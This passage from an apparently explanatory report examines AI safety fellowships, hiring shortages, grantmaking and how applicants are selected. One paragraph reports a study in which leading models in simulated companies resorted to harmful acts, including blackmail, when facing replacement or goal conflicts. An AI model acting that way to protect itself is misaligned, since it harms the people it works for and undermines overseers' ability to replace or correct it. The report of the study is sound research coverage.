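A fellow chooses a whole project only once or twice during the fellowship, and it can take a year or more for anyone to find out whether the question was worth asking. A short fellowship is therefore better at teaching people to run a project than to choose one. The opening weeks at LASR Labs and in MATS's Anthropic stream help a little because fellows have to compare several ideas, but fellows never learn how the projects they passed over would have turned out.

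A mentor's help makes the fellow's final paper hard to interpret. If the mentor suggested the question, supplied the code and pointed out the flaw in the first experiment, a good result shows that the fellow can carry out a plan, but not whether they could have made one. An employer who needs someone to work on an existing project may not mind, but one who wants someone to lead a new project will have to ask the mentor who decided what.

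Longer programmes give fellows more chances to make their own research decisions and learn from them. During a MATS extension, Ines might finish the first project and choose the second herself, with less guidance from her mentor. Astra's five months leave some time to recover from a bad start. Neither is long enough for her to see the results of many of her own decisions.

### Pressure to publish

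Teams at LASR Labs have to submit a paper in week twelve, even if they find out in week seven that their idea doesn't work. MATS fellows don't have to submit a paper by the end of the program, but they need some work to show when they apply for the extension. Fellows in both programs therefore have a reason to avoid questions that might take six months to produce any answer.

Deadlines can also make results less reliable. Ines's experiment ended with a gap too small to mean much. Suppose that the model really behaves the same whether or not it can tell that someone is testing it, and that she tries 20 new wordings and reports the one with the largest gap. If each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, and they are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is

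1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

She could do this without being dishonest if she were short of time and convinced that the effect was there. A mentor can catch it by asking how many versions she tried.

There are still good reasons for the deadline. Beginners often keep improving a project without finishing it, and a paper gives other researchers something to criticise and employers something to read. Fellows have also done good work under a deadline. Three papers from LASR Labs were accepted for the main programme of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers are not connected to the fellowship. At Anthropic, more than 65% of fellows have published work from their time there. Some of the others may still be writing, and some may have been right to abandon a bad idea. OpenAI's rule seems better suited to a short project because a fellow can hand in a benchmark or a data set, which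 is useful even without a surprising result.

### Whose questions fellows work on

The people who choose the mentors also have a good deal of influence over what the next generation of researchers will study. Garg collected the projects and mentor streams published by MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal fellowship, and labelled each by research theme. Garg sees each project as a senior person's bet on what is worth pursuing, and the lists together as showing the field's priorities.

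MATS mostly supports empirical research. The guide to its winter 2027 round lists 56 streams, 34 of them on the empirical track. Only six are on the theory track, and four of those are also on the empirical track. Streams vary a lot in size, so the share of fellows on each track may differ. An applicant who wants to do purely mathematical work can choose between two streams, ARC's and Richard Ngo's.

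Most beginners benefit from working on a question their mentor supplies. They would probably choose a worse one themselves, and a mentor can give much better advice on a familiar problem. This arrangement suits people with unusual ideas less well, because they need a mentor willing to supervise work outside the mentor's own agenda. Some mentors are willing, including the biosecurity mentor who lets the fellow choose the question.

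Another worry about company fellowships is that the company pays the fellows and sets the priorities, which might steer them away from embarrassing subjects. Anthropic's fellows have published at least one result that reflects badly on the whole industry. They put 16 leading models in simulated companies, with the ability to send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict over goals, some models from every lab resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. However, this example doesn't show which projects fellows never proposed.

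Fellows sometimes develop new ideas instead of repeating their mentor's. MATS, which has an incentive to highlight its successes, credits its programme with incubating several research agendas, including the use of sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Many other researchers later took up this technique.

A fellow also picks up a mentor's blind spots. If a mentor overrates a line of research, the fellow will probably learn to overrate it too, and may pass that view on to someone they supervise at SPAR a year later. Working with a second mentor who disagrees with the first is a simple precaution, and some of ARC's fellows already work with more than one mentor.

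## Which people the field lacks

One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, yet many posts in the field stay empty for months. Both facts come from *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Many research fellowships also accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many take fewer people than they have room for, according to Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing about hiring.

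In technical research, employers mainly lack people who can supervise. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, and that growing too fast overwhelms an organisation's senior staff. Employers therefore want people who need little supervision, and they turn down promising juniors even when they could afford to pay them.

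Teichman's study is a summary of impressions, not a count. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviewees worked in governance. Some large organisations were an exception because their senior staff had time to spare, but internal limits on headcount kept them from hiring.

### How supervision limits the number of jobs

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the limit. Suppose that the field has S senior researchers who each supervise m juniors, that a junior needs T years of supervision, and that a share p of juniors then become senior. There are S × m junior places, and one in T of them comes free each year, so

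places open each year = S × m / T

new seniors each year = S × m × p / T

If 300 seniors each supervise three juniors for three years, 300 places open each year. If 40% of juniors go on to become senior (p = 0.4), 120 do so each year. The other 180 leave the field or take jobs in which they supervise nobody.

The 300 includes only places that people vacate. The 120 new seniors would add 360 places the following year if they all began to supervise at once and employers could pay for it. The number of seniors would also grow by 40% a year. McAleese's counts imply growth of about 26% for technical staff, so at least one of the invented numbers is probably too generous.

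If each senior took on five juniors instead of three, 500 places would open each year. But if the juniors got so much less attention that only 20% became senior, the field would gain 100 seniors a year instead of 120. Better training could help more. If it cut the supervision a junior needs from three years to two, the same 300 seniors could take on 450 people a year, and 180 of them would become senior. A course that only produces more applicants would not increase the number of places or the number of new seniors.

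Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about seven or eight for each of the 300 places. The real gap is smaller, partly because some people do several fellowships but need only one job. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher who had already completed LASR Labs and MATS. Other fellows already have a job or go back to a degree, especially after part-time programmes such as SPAR. Universities, governments and companies that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations also hire some fellows.

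If we guess that the average person completes one and a half fellowships and that a third of these people don't need a new job, 2,250 completed fellowships would leave 1,000 people looking for work, still more than three for each place.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

Employers want different kinds of researcher. In early 2024 MATS held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting half an hour to two hours, with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. It sorted researchers into three types.

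An iterator runs experiments quickly on an existing agenda and uses each result to choose the next one. MATS's main example was Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of experimental projects. A connector links experiments to theory and creates new agendas, as Paul Christiano has done. An amplifier knows enough to do useful research but is better at managing people and projects or explaining the work. Most experienced researchers are a mixture of these types.

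| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | strong almost everywhere, and the first choice of most employers | still the first choice, but employers expected AI to do more of the work |
| Connector | low, except for people with a record of good ideas | most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
| Amplifier | strongest in organisations of 10 to 30 people | growing, especially in governance and policy |

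MATS began the 2024 study to check a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders, and found it only partly true. Most small organisations had formed around one connector's ideas and needed people to test them. One interviewee, asked about hiring another person with big ideas, replied, "The ideas would have to be really good." Organisations started to look for amplifiers at about 20 staff, when the founders could no longer manage everyone themselves.

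A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the most important people their team was trying to hire. One of the study's main contributors saw no contradiction. Interviewees had asked for things like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. One new manager could make room for five to ten more iterators, so a team that needs few managers may still be unable to grow until it hires one.

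Another reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS could not interview organisations that did not exist yet, which would need connectors most. The 2024 results are therefore more useful for getting a job than for identifying what research the field is missing.

By late 2025, employers still wanted iterators most, but they had begun to worry about how long this would last. Teichman said that frontier AI companies wanted something closer to a mix of iterator and connector, or at least iterators with exceptional research taste. Asked how well the 2024 study had held up, Teichman thought that the three types still made sense, and that such predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change". The two studies had different interviewers, and the second also covered governance, so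 small differences between them mean little.

### What AI agents do to junior jobs

Some teams at frontier AI companies told Teichman that how they worked had "completely changed" in three years. They were starting to let AI agents build whole software features. Senior engineers got far more out of the agents than juniors did, because they noticed when the code was badly designed and told the agent what to fix. Juniors often accepted whatever the agents produced, and someone had to rewrite the code later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

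This also changes how useful a junior is to a mentor. A few years ago, Ines could have been useful in her first month by running experiments her mentor had no time for. If an agent can run them overnight, the mentor has to justify the time spent training her by what she will be able to do in two years. Employers already risked losing the people they trained, so automation could strengthen the case for someone else to pay for training, even as it reduces the number of junior jobs.

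Evidence from 2026 supports the finding only in part. Zurek, writing in May, also saw demand moving towards more experienced people, but relied largely on Teichman's interviews, along with research by BlueDot Impact. Programmes still train experimenters, and most streams in MATS's winter 2027 round are empirical. If BlueDot is right that beginners should leave the coding to AI, juniors might acquire research taste sooner, and entry standards would rise without excluding them.

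AI may also replace senior people. Luke Muehlhauser (2026) notes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Such work had required highly skilled security specialists. Muehlhauser also reports that many employees of frontier AI companies expect AI to take over AI research and development completely within a year or two. If they are right, someone who began three years of supervised research in 2026 would finish after AI had taken over that work.

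The 2025 finding rests on employers' impressions of engineers who used agents that have since improved a great deal. The complaint about badly designed code will probably become outdated sooner than the more general complaint that somebody has to know which results to trust. A proper test would give junior and senior people the same agents and the same safety research problems, then compare their results.

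### Security, government and operations

Outside technical research, employers often ask for less experience. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people running AI safety organisations. Several said they could hire a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, after a BlueDot course or a fellowship. One to three years was also plenty for policy jobs. Respondents had the most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI safety.

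Job advertisements show a similar pattern, though they miss part of the demand. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* found that most posts advertised in 2023 and 2024 were for people with one to nine years of experience. But employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, and they may not advertise such posts.

Research managers are especially hard to find, according to Zurek. They don't have to be outstanding researchers, so someone who would do average research might achieve more by keeping several other people's projects on track.

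AI companies sought information security skills in nearly half of the jobs they advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Regulators also need some security specialists, but very few programmes train them for AI safety work. Zurek thought starting more programmes would probably be worthwhile, but only if models like Mythos left people enough work to do.

Governance organisations need people with experience inside government. Teichman's interviewees described technically strong applicants who didn't know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch, or what a regulator could require. Applicants can learn much of this from books, but it takes longer to learn when to raise an issue, how to work with opponents, and when to compromise. Interviewees thought newcomers learned these skills by working in a government office, and that writing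 a policy paper alone was a poor substitute.

A policy job may also require someone to live in Washington or Brussels, hold a particular citizenship, obtain a security clearance or have a law degree, which narrows the choice further. Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. But policy organisations publish almost nothing about whom they need, and the most thorough account Zurek found was from 2023.

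Operations work ranges from payroll to running a fellowship. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they find it harder to fill jobs such as programme manager, which may involve deciding which applicants or projects matter most. Senior people who could become head of operations or chief of staff are the scarcest. Employers mostly find junior people who care about AI safety or experienced managers who have never thought about it. They may have to delay hiring researchers until they fill the senior post.

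Field-builders, who run courses and fellowships or advise donors, need to know even more about the field. Zurek got into field-building through six months on Constellation's Astra Fellowship and could not imagine entering it from outside the community without something similar. Students who organise university groups already have some of the experience needed, but most want to become researchers, who tend to earn more.

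It is harder to tell whether AI safety lacks leaders. Zurek had heard of several organisations that spent a long time looking for a leader, but found no systematic data. In most companies and political parties, people compete to be in charge because the top job brings more money and status. In AI safety, a technical researcher may do just as well with less risk. When no suitable leader turns up, a researcher may take the job out of duty, and outsiders see only that the post has been filled.

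Zurek had worked in AI safety for only four months when the review came out, though several people with more experience commented on a draft. Zurek warned that much of the evidence came from a few sources, mainly MATS and one large funder. The review is most useful as a summary of what employers have said, and its conclusions about leaders and policy staff are the least certain.

### Grantmakers

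The large funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide, puts all donations to AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. Coefficient alone gave more than $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

The field has few grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. In two and a half years at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw the team reject or delay proposals because it had no time to examine them properly, even though they probably deserved funding.

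Alfrink made much the same complaint in 2019. Some grantmakers disagreed then, but grantmakers are now making it themselves. Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people in a hiring round than it had planned to. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

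The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced that this had to happen. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that another fund hires people for a month or two to give away millions. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do it too, or it doesn't and the other fund is doing harm. He also worried that thousands of clever people would answer an urgent appeal and then learn that the funder wanted someone with six years of experience.

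Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might still lack money because it wanted donors other than Coefficient, because its next project was less valuable than its last, or because it was waiting for someone to look at its application. The new staff would spend most of their time working out what the field lacked and persuading someone to start it, which is slower than judging applications.

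Muehlhauser said that several successful grantmakers had joined straight from university, though a reader noted that all of them had gone to Harvard or Oxford. But Coefficient could take on only so many young people before it needed more experienced managers. Grantmaking therefore has the same problem as research, which is that few people can teach the many who might learn to do it.

Most of this evidence comes from people connected to Coefficient. Muehlhauser was recruiting for it, Hazell had only just left, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from it. McAleese's figure of 1,100 people in the field works out to one grantmaker for every 18 to 37 people, which makes the shortage look less severe. But this ratio leaves out people who would be working on AI safety if someone had found and funded them, and Muehlhauser wants new grantmakers to look for those people.

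### Why training favours researchers

More than 20 fellowships train researchers. In 2026 about seven others, with roughly 300 places between them, trained people for journalism, communications, government, founding organisations or running student groups. Some people in the field think this imbalance causes many of the other shortages.

One argument is that fellowships, which admit a small percentage of applicants, select people mainly for their research ability. Those who get in meet employers and show that they care about the subject, which later gives them an advantage in applying for jobs in management, policy or advocacy too. Someone who narrowly misses out on a research fellowship might have been exceptional at one of those jobs but never gets one. Others see that nearly every programme is for researchers and conclude that the field has no use for them. On this account, many organisations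 therefore have people doing the work they are second best at.

Research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Some organisations hiring for other posts get hundreds of applications but find at most five people with the ability, commitment and knowledge of AI safety they want.

Some people who hire for technical teams are less worried, because they would rather teach a researcher to manage than teach a manager enough machine learning to prioritise projects. This argument is reasonable for the head of a research team but weaker for someone running a conference or a finance department. Among 349 leadership posts on the 80,000 Hours job board, about half listed management as a main skill and fewer than one in ten listed research. However, these labels cover only the most important skills, and organisations fill many senior posts without advertising them.

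Before the 25 interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the same team ran a smaller study on generalists, based on seven interviews and one written reply from senior people who run organisations or hire for them. Most of these organisations worked on field-building or governance. Nearly all the participants said or implied that a personal connection was the most reliable way into a generalist job. One participant worked as a matchmaker, and about half of the jobs they filled were close to operations. But a small research organisation reported no shortage, because it had just filled its operations post through a referral. Organisations with good contacts may therefore not notice a shortage that is obvious to others.

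Participants disagreed about how much newcomers need to know. Several thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in a few weeks for most generalist jobs. One organisation had hired someone with no experience of the field, who quickly made the organisation much more efficient. A former head of a national AI safety group doubted that this would usually work without a lot of individual mentoring. The people who ran the study were trying to enter the field as generalists themselves and acknowledged that this could bias them towards seeing a shortage.

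In follow-up interviews, one hiring manager reported routinely finding at least 20 people in each round who looked immediately qualified, but another organisation found that some applicants with impressive operations records did badly when it tried them out. Three organisations had trouble judging experience from outside the field. A reader with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had dismissed former government employees as too rigid and rule-bound, although public health staff constantly have to act on new problems without enough information.

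Zurek wrote that there were "close to no pools of candidates" with field-building experience outside the AI safety community, apart from organisers in effective altruism. This astonished readers, one of whom pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group founded 130 years ago, with about four million members and chapters in every state. Trade unions, religious movements and voter registration campaigns also employ tens of thousands of organisers between them.

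Zurek agreed that such people existed but said they were hard to reach, since they share no professional community and rarely have "fieldbuilding" in their job titles. The reader answered that the field might be looking in the wrong places. This seems right about finding people, because a recruiter can search for union organisers or chapter directors easily enough. But an organiser would still have to learn about AI safety and want to work on it, and employers won't know how long that takes until they hire a few.

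### Whether more organisations would help

In 2023, when money was tighter, some people thought the main problem was too few organisations. New safety groups were rejecting applicants who could have contributed within three months. Experienced engineers were willing to leave technology companies for a stable job, but not for short grants as independent researchers. One rough guess was that there were twice as many capable candidates as jobs, counting only people who could contribute within a month, and 20 times as many, counting people who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor.

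Supporters of this view thought little would be lost if half of the new organisations failed, since many of their staff would otherwise not have worked on AI safety. In response to the shortage of mentors, they argued that every mentor had once been a beginner, and that many people who could supervise worked at large companies with few newcomers. New organisations would give these people somewhere to supervise. In the model above, that would raise the number of seniors who supervise without the field having to wait years for juniors to become senior.

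A new organisation would help less if its founder had already been a busy mentor, because founders have to raise money and hire staff, and might supervise fewer people than before for a year or two. New organisations also compete for the same experienced managers. The 2023 argument was optimistic about operations staff, whom at least one new organisation had found easy to recruit. By 2026, however, employers described senior operations staff as among the hardest people to find.

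The supply of money has changed most since then, and funders now look for founders themselves. In September 2026, the funding platform Manifund listed Project Tailwind, a call for people willing to start new AI safety organisations. Zurek guessed that at most a few dozen new organisations start each year, and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of potential founders, and thought the field might instead lack people to support them.

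## How applicants are selected and hired

Most applications to AI safety fellowships fail, many after a good deal of work. An applicant who writes as yeedrag logged about 22 hours on MATS alone in late 2025. The general form took 4 hours, and the questions for individual streams took 13. The next stage was a two-hour online coding test, on which yeedrag scored a perfect 600. Applicants have to keep changing a program they have just written, so tidy code helps. A mentor whose stream yeedrag hadn't applied to then asked for a research proposal, which took another 3 hours, but MATS did not make an offer.

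The log covers six other programmes, including MARS, a mostly online programme that begins with two weeks in Cambridge.

| Programme | Hours | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | stream questions, coding test, research proposal | rejected |
| Astra | 15.5, reusing the MATS coding score | essays, research exercise, interview | offer |
| SPAR | 9 | project questions, two half-hour interviews | offer |
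| MARS | 4 | short form, then project questions | rejected |
| LASR Labs | 4 | form, machine-learning test | withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | form, recorded answers, one-hour interview | offer |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 3 | form, programming test | no decision yet |

That makes 61 hours, about a week and a half of full-time work, for three offers. A misunderstanding about how selection worked nearly lost yeedrag one of them. SPAR first sent a rejection from every project, and the organisers corrected it after the two mentors who had held the interviews wrote to ask what had happened.

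Astra's exercise was the closest to real research. Applicants got a topic and had five hours to think of hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. In the interview that followed, yeedrag ran out of time on a coding problem and struggled to discuss a research idea from the application form, but still got the place.

For its winter 2027 round, MATS moved the stream questions, which were the longest part of yeedrag's application, to a later stage. Applicants first write two longer answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those on the empirical track then do one or two assessments of research taste and coding, with the coding assessment taking three to five hours. Only applicants who pass these stages choose streams, and the streams' mentors may add their own interviews and tasks. After mentors rank the applicants and applicants rank the streams, MATS uses both rankings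 to make each successful applicant a single offer.

### Acceptance rates

Published acceptance rates range from about 1% to 20%, because programmes differ and the people quoting the rates count different things. Mikhail's May 2026 guide to the fellowships and Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* give estimates, while MATS has published a full count.

| Programme | Round | Rate | Basis |
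|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants |
| SPAR | autumn 2025 | 18 to 20% | yeedrag's and Mikhail's figures; Mikhail's is for people who applied to three to five projects |
| Pivotal | late 2025 | about 3.5% | the programme's own estimate |
| ERA | late 2025 | about 1% | yeedrag's recollection |
| Full-time technical fellowships | 2026 | 3 to 10% | Mikhail's estimate |
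| "Many" research fellowships | 2026 | below 3% | Zurek's research, then unpublished |

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows how much the offer rate depends on which applicants are counted. A first screen removed about 10% of the 2,203 applicants, and a score based on their written applications removed another 1,187. Mentors considered the remaining 804 and ranked 189 of them. Offers went to 5.7% of all applicants and nearly 16% of those who reached the mentors.

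Zurek and Mikhail do not necessarily disagree. Zurek was describing many fellowships, not the average one, and Mikhail was guessing at the range for full-time technical programmes and had no exact rates for most programmes. MATS falls within Mikhail's range, and Pivotal is near the bottom of it. ERA is one of the fellowships Zurek was describing, if yeedrag remembered correctly.

An acceptance rate also depends on how easy it is to apply. yeedrag had heard that MATS accepted about 8% of applicants in the previous round. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) shortened its first form so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. The acceptance rate then fell, which may partly be because more people decided to apply. Within SPAR, the odds depend on the project. The most popular one in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*.

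None of these figures is a person's chance of getting in somewhere. If someone had a 5% chance at each of five programmes, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one offer would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

In practice the decisions are related, because evaluators tend to agree on who is strong. Strong applicants therefore have better chances than this, and weak applicants have worse ones.

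### How well applications predict performance

MATS (2026) analysed five rounds of applications to see what predicted success. In each of three rounds, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a 70 to 78% chance of having outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one on the coding test. But among applicants who became fellows, scores barely predicted mentors' ratings. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 for the three rounds, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

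The test may still be useful, because mentors rate only the people who get in, and most of them had done well on it. If the test keeps out people who can't program, the difference between a good score and an excellent one may not matter much afterwards. Each correlation is also based on only 57 to 71 fellows. The analysis still recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight, and MATS has kept some kind of coding assessment.

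Combining everything in the application improved the predictions, though not by much. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the full application accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. These figures are probably too high, because a formula with several inputs will fit some coincidences when it is based on only about 60 people. According to the analysis, an application can help identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but ranking the best fifth is "largely guesswork".

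For the summer 2026 round, MATS used a language model to score the written applications. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Applicants may not use a language model to write their answers unless a form allows it, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one stream and set a five-hour task for some of the applicants who passed the first selection. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the application score and the task score among the 87 who completed the task. All 87 had already passed the first selection, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one for the coding test.

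Research on hiring in general gives a better idea of what a good test can do. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues discuss their 2022 meta-analysis of studies on how well selection methods predict job performance in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
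| Work sample | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions and marks the answers against set criteria. A work sample is a piece of the job itself, such as Astra's research exercise. Earlier reviews put the correlation between work sample scores and job performance at 0.54. Those reviews tried to correct for the fact that only successful applicants receive ratings, a problem MATS also has, but they made large corrections to many studies that hardly needed them.

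Even the best method on the list accounts for only about 18% of the variation in performance (0.42² ≈ 0.18). The correlations are averages over many kinds of job, and in roughly one setting in ten the correlation for structured interviews would be below 0.18. Still, AI safety employers would probably learn more about an applicant from an hour of planned questions than from an hour of conversation, and they would learn very little from the length of experience on a CV. The list doesn't cover references, which these employers trust most.

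### Why programmes turn away good applicants

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, and 200 of them would do excellent work. A test passes 80% of those 200 and fails 80% of everyone else.

strong applicants who pass = 200 × 0.8 = 160

others who pass = 1,800 × 0.2 = 360

The programme now has 520 people it can't tell apart, so it picks 100 of them at random. About 31 of those are strong (100 × 160/520), and the programme rejects the other 169 strong applicants. Even with a perfect test, it would have rejected 100 of them for lack of places, so the other 69 rejections are due to errors in the test.

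A structured interview as accurate as the one in the table would do about as well. If performance and interview scores both follow a bell curve, the top 100 interviewees would include about 33 of the 200 strong applicants.

A second test, as accurate as the first but independent of it, would raise the number of strong people admitted from 31 to 64. This is a good reason for several stages, but 520 people would have to take the second test to fill 100 places. Real tests also tend to share some errors. For example, a good researcher who programs slowly would fail both tests if both were coding tests.

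### Why employers ask someone who has worked with you

In interviews in late 2025, hiring managers told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with the person themselves, followed by a strong recommendation from a researcher they trusted. Either counted for more than degrees, interviews or even publications. A bad hire does these employers a lot of harm because they have so few people to supervise newcomers.

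Ines's mentor knows who spotted the flaw in her first experiment, and whether she checked for it without a reminder the next time. If the mentor has supervised 15 other fellows and the employer has hired two of them, the employer can work out what the mentor means by "very good." One interviewee said that "every professor says their students are brilliant," so a letter from an unknown professor is much harder to interpret.

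MATS's own data give this belief only modest support. In *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, against 7.2% of the rest. Many of the applicants with such referees had presumably already worked in the field, which would have helped them anyway. *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from an earlier round. Mentors later rated those with a referee in the field slightly higher, at 7.65 against 7.31 out of 10, but knowing about the referee added nothing to what reviewers had already learned from the application. Both analyses recorded where referees worked but not what they wrote, so neither is a proper test of a detailed recommendation.

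A fellowship gives an employer much more evidence about an applicant than an interview does. Twelve weeks at 40 hours a week is 480 hours of work, compared with five hours for Astra's exercise. Companies that run their own fellowships use them as long job interviews. More than 40% of the first group of Anthropic fellows later joined the company full time. Opportunities for Youth's *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* (2026) lists the steps in Anthropic's selection process as an application review, reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and research discussions. The program doesn't require previous machine-learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

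Applying for a job afterwards involves many of the same steps. Ines sends the nonprofit her paper and code, does a short task and has an interview. The nonprofit calls her mentor and then offers her a paid work trial, in which she joins the team's project and sees whether she likes working there. The MATS Residency asks for one piece of representative work, a research plan and two references, then interviews applicants or gives them a paid work test. For its long research posts, both referees must have directly supervised or evaluated the applicant's work. MATS assesses the quality of the work, "not the titles or credentials on your CV", and lets referees vouch for confidential work.

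### Research and product posts at frontier AI companies

A good reference from a fellowship helps much more with some jobs at frontier AI companies than with others. These companies have separate jobs for research, where people look for new safety methods, and implementation, where people build those methods into products.

Suppose a researcher finds a method that makes a model refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks. An engineer in an implementation post then has to add the method to a product without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. If the method also makes the model refuse to fix an ordinary security bug, customers will complain. People outside the company can't practise this work because they don't have its models, code or users.

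Companies mostly fill these implementation posts with their own engineers, who already know the systems, so a fellow has little chance of getting one, even with a good paper. Fellows have a better chance at a research post, especially if they know a subject such as evaluations well or are strongly committed to safety. Some interviewees suggested giving fellows a large shared codebase to work in, where they would have to understand other people's code and get their changes approved. This would only partly help, because fellows still wouldn't learn how a particular company's products work.

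### Who loses out

Relying on references favours people who already know someone in the field. Newcomers have trouble getting a good placement because they have no earlier placement to provide a good reference. But Astra and ERA both made offers to yeedrag, whose two referees were a manager at an insurance company and a professor who didn't work on AI safety. Part-time programmes such as SPAR can also provide a first referee in the field. Still, someone who has never met a researcher and lives in a city without an AI safety group is at a disadvantage compared with an equally able student at Berkeley.

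Visas are another barrier. MATS can arrange a visa for Berkeley and may offer a place in London to people who can't get one, but it doesn't provide visa support for London. Someone who needs a visa for both countries may have to take part remotely, and whether they can depends mainly on the mentor. Anthropic's fellows may work remotely only if they are based in the United States, Britain or Canada. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in a few rich countries, and that the few open to everyone are for technical people.

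The process also favours people with free time. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow from South Africa described several programmes setting deadlines on the same weekend, which are much harder to meet for someone with a full-time job than for a student. Spending 20 minutes on each of ten possible mentors takes more than three hours before the applicant has answered any questions. During one timed test, the monitoring software ended the session without explanation, and the application was saved only because the applicant had also recorded the screen. An applicant in 2024 had nine MATS interviews in one week and spent 31 hours in total, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*.

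All this makes selection less accurate as well as less fair. If a good candidate writes a poor answer because three deadlines fell on one Sunday, the answer reflects their schedule rather than their ability. Some of these candidates apply again and get in. In summer 2026, 569 MATS applicants, about a quarter of the total, had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. It is hard to say how many good people the field loses this way, since nobody seems to have counted those who gave up.

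### Shorter trials and better references

Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials. They thought they could try out four or five times as many people as in a three-month fellowship, though the trials would produce less finished research. Only three such trials fit into twelve weeks, so the employers must have assumed that each person would also need less supervision or that more people would take part at once. A short trial could easily take more of a mentor's time per week than a fellowship, because every new person has to learn how the project works.

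Neel Nanda's stream at MATS already does something similar. For summer 2026, it planned to give about 32 applicants five weeks of online training and then choose about 8 of them for the full programme. Fourteen people who went through the training had failed MATS's scoring, but mentors ranked 8 of them, mostly through Nanda's separate process. Weeks of direct observation clearly changed the decisions, but whether the decisions improved will depend on how those fellows do.

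Other interviewees wanted more time, because three months was often too short to distinguish someone who works independently from someone who does well under close supervision. A four-week trial can show whether an applicant writes reliable code and takes criticism well, which may be enough for a post running experiments, but not whether they would choose a good project. Applicants must also leave a job or a degree for a month with no promise of anything afterwards, so the people who find the present system hardest might not be able to take part.

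A cheaper proposal is for every mentor to fill in the same evaluation form at the end of a fellowship, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare fellows from different programmes, and fellows with lesser-known mentors would have more useful evidence to show than a general letter of praise.

The ratings MATS already collects from mentors show a weakness in this idea. Mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on the others too, so most of the variation reflects a single overall impression. An employer may therefore learn little more from four separate scores than from one. Mentors would also have a reason to be generous if they knew the form would affect someone's career. Asking for examples and comparisons would help, because "among the best three of the 15 fellows I have supervised" is harder to inflate than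 9 out of 10.

### Referrals and rejection letters

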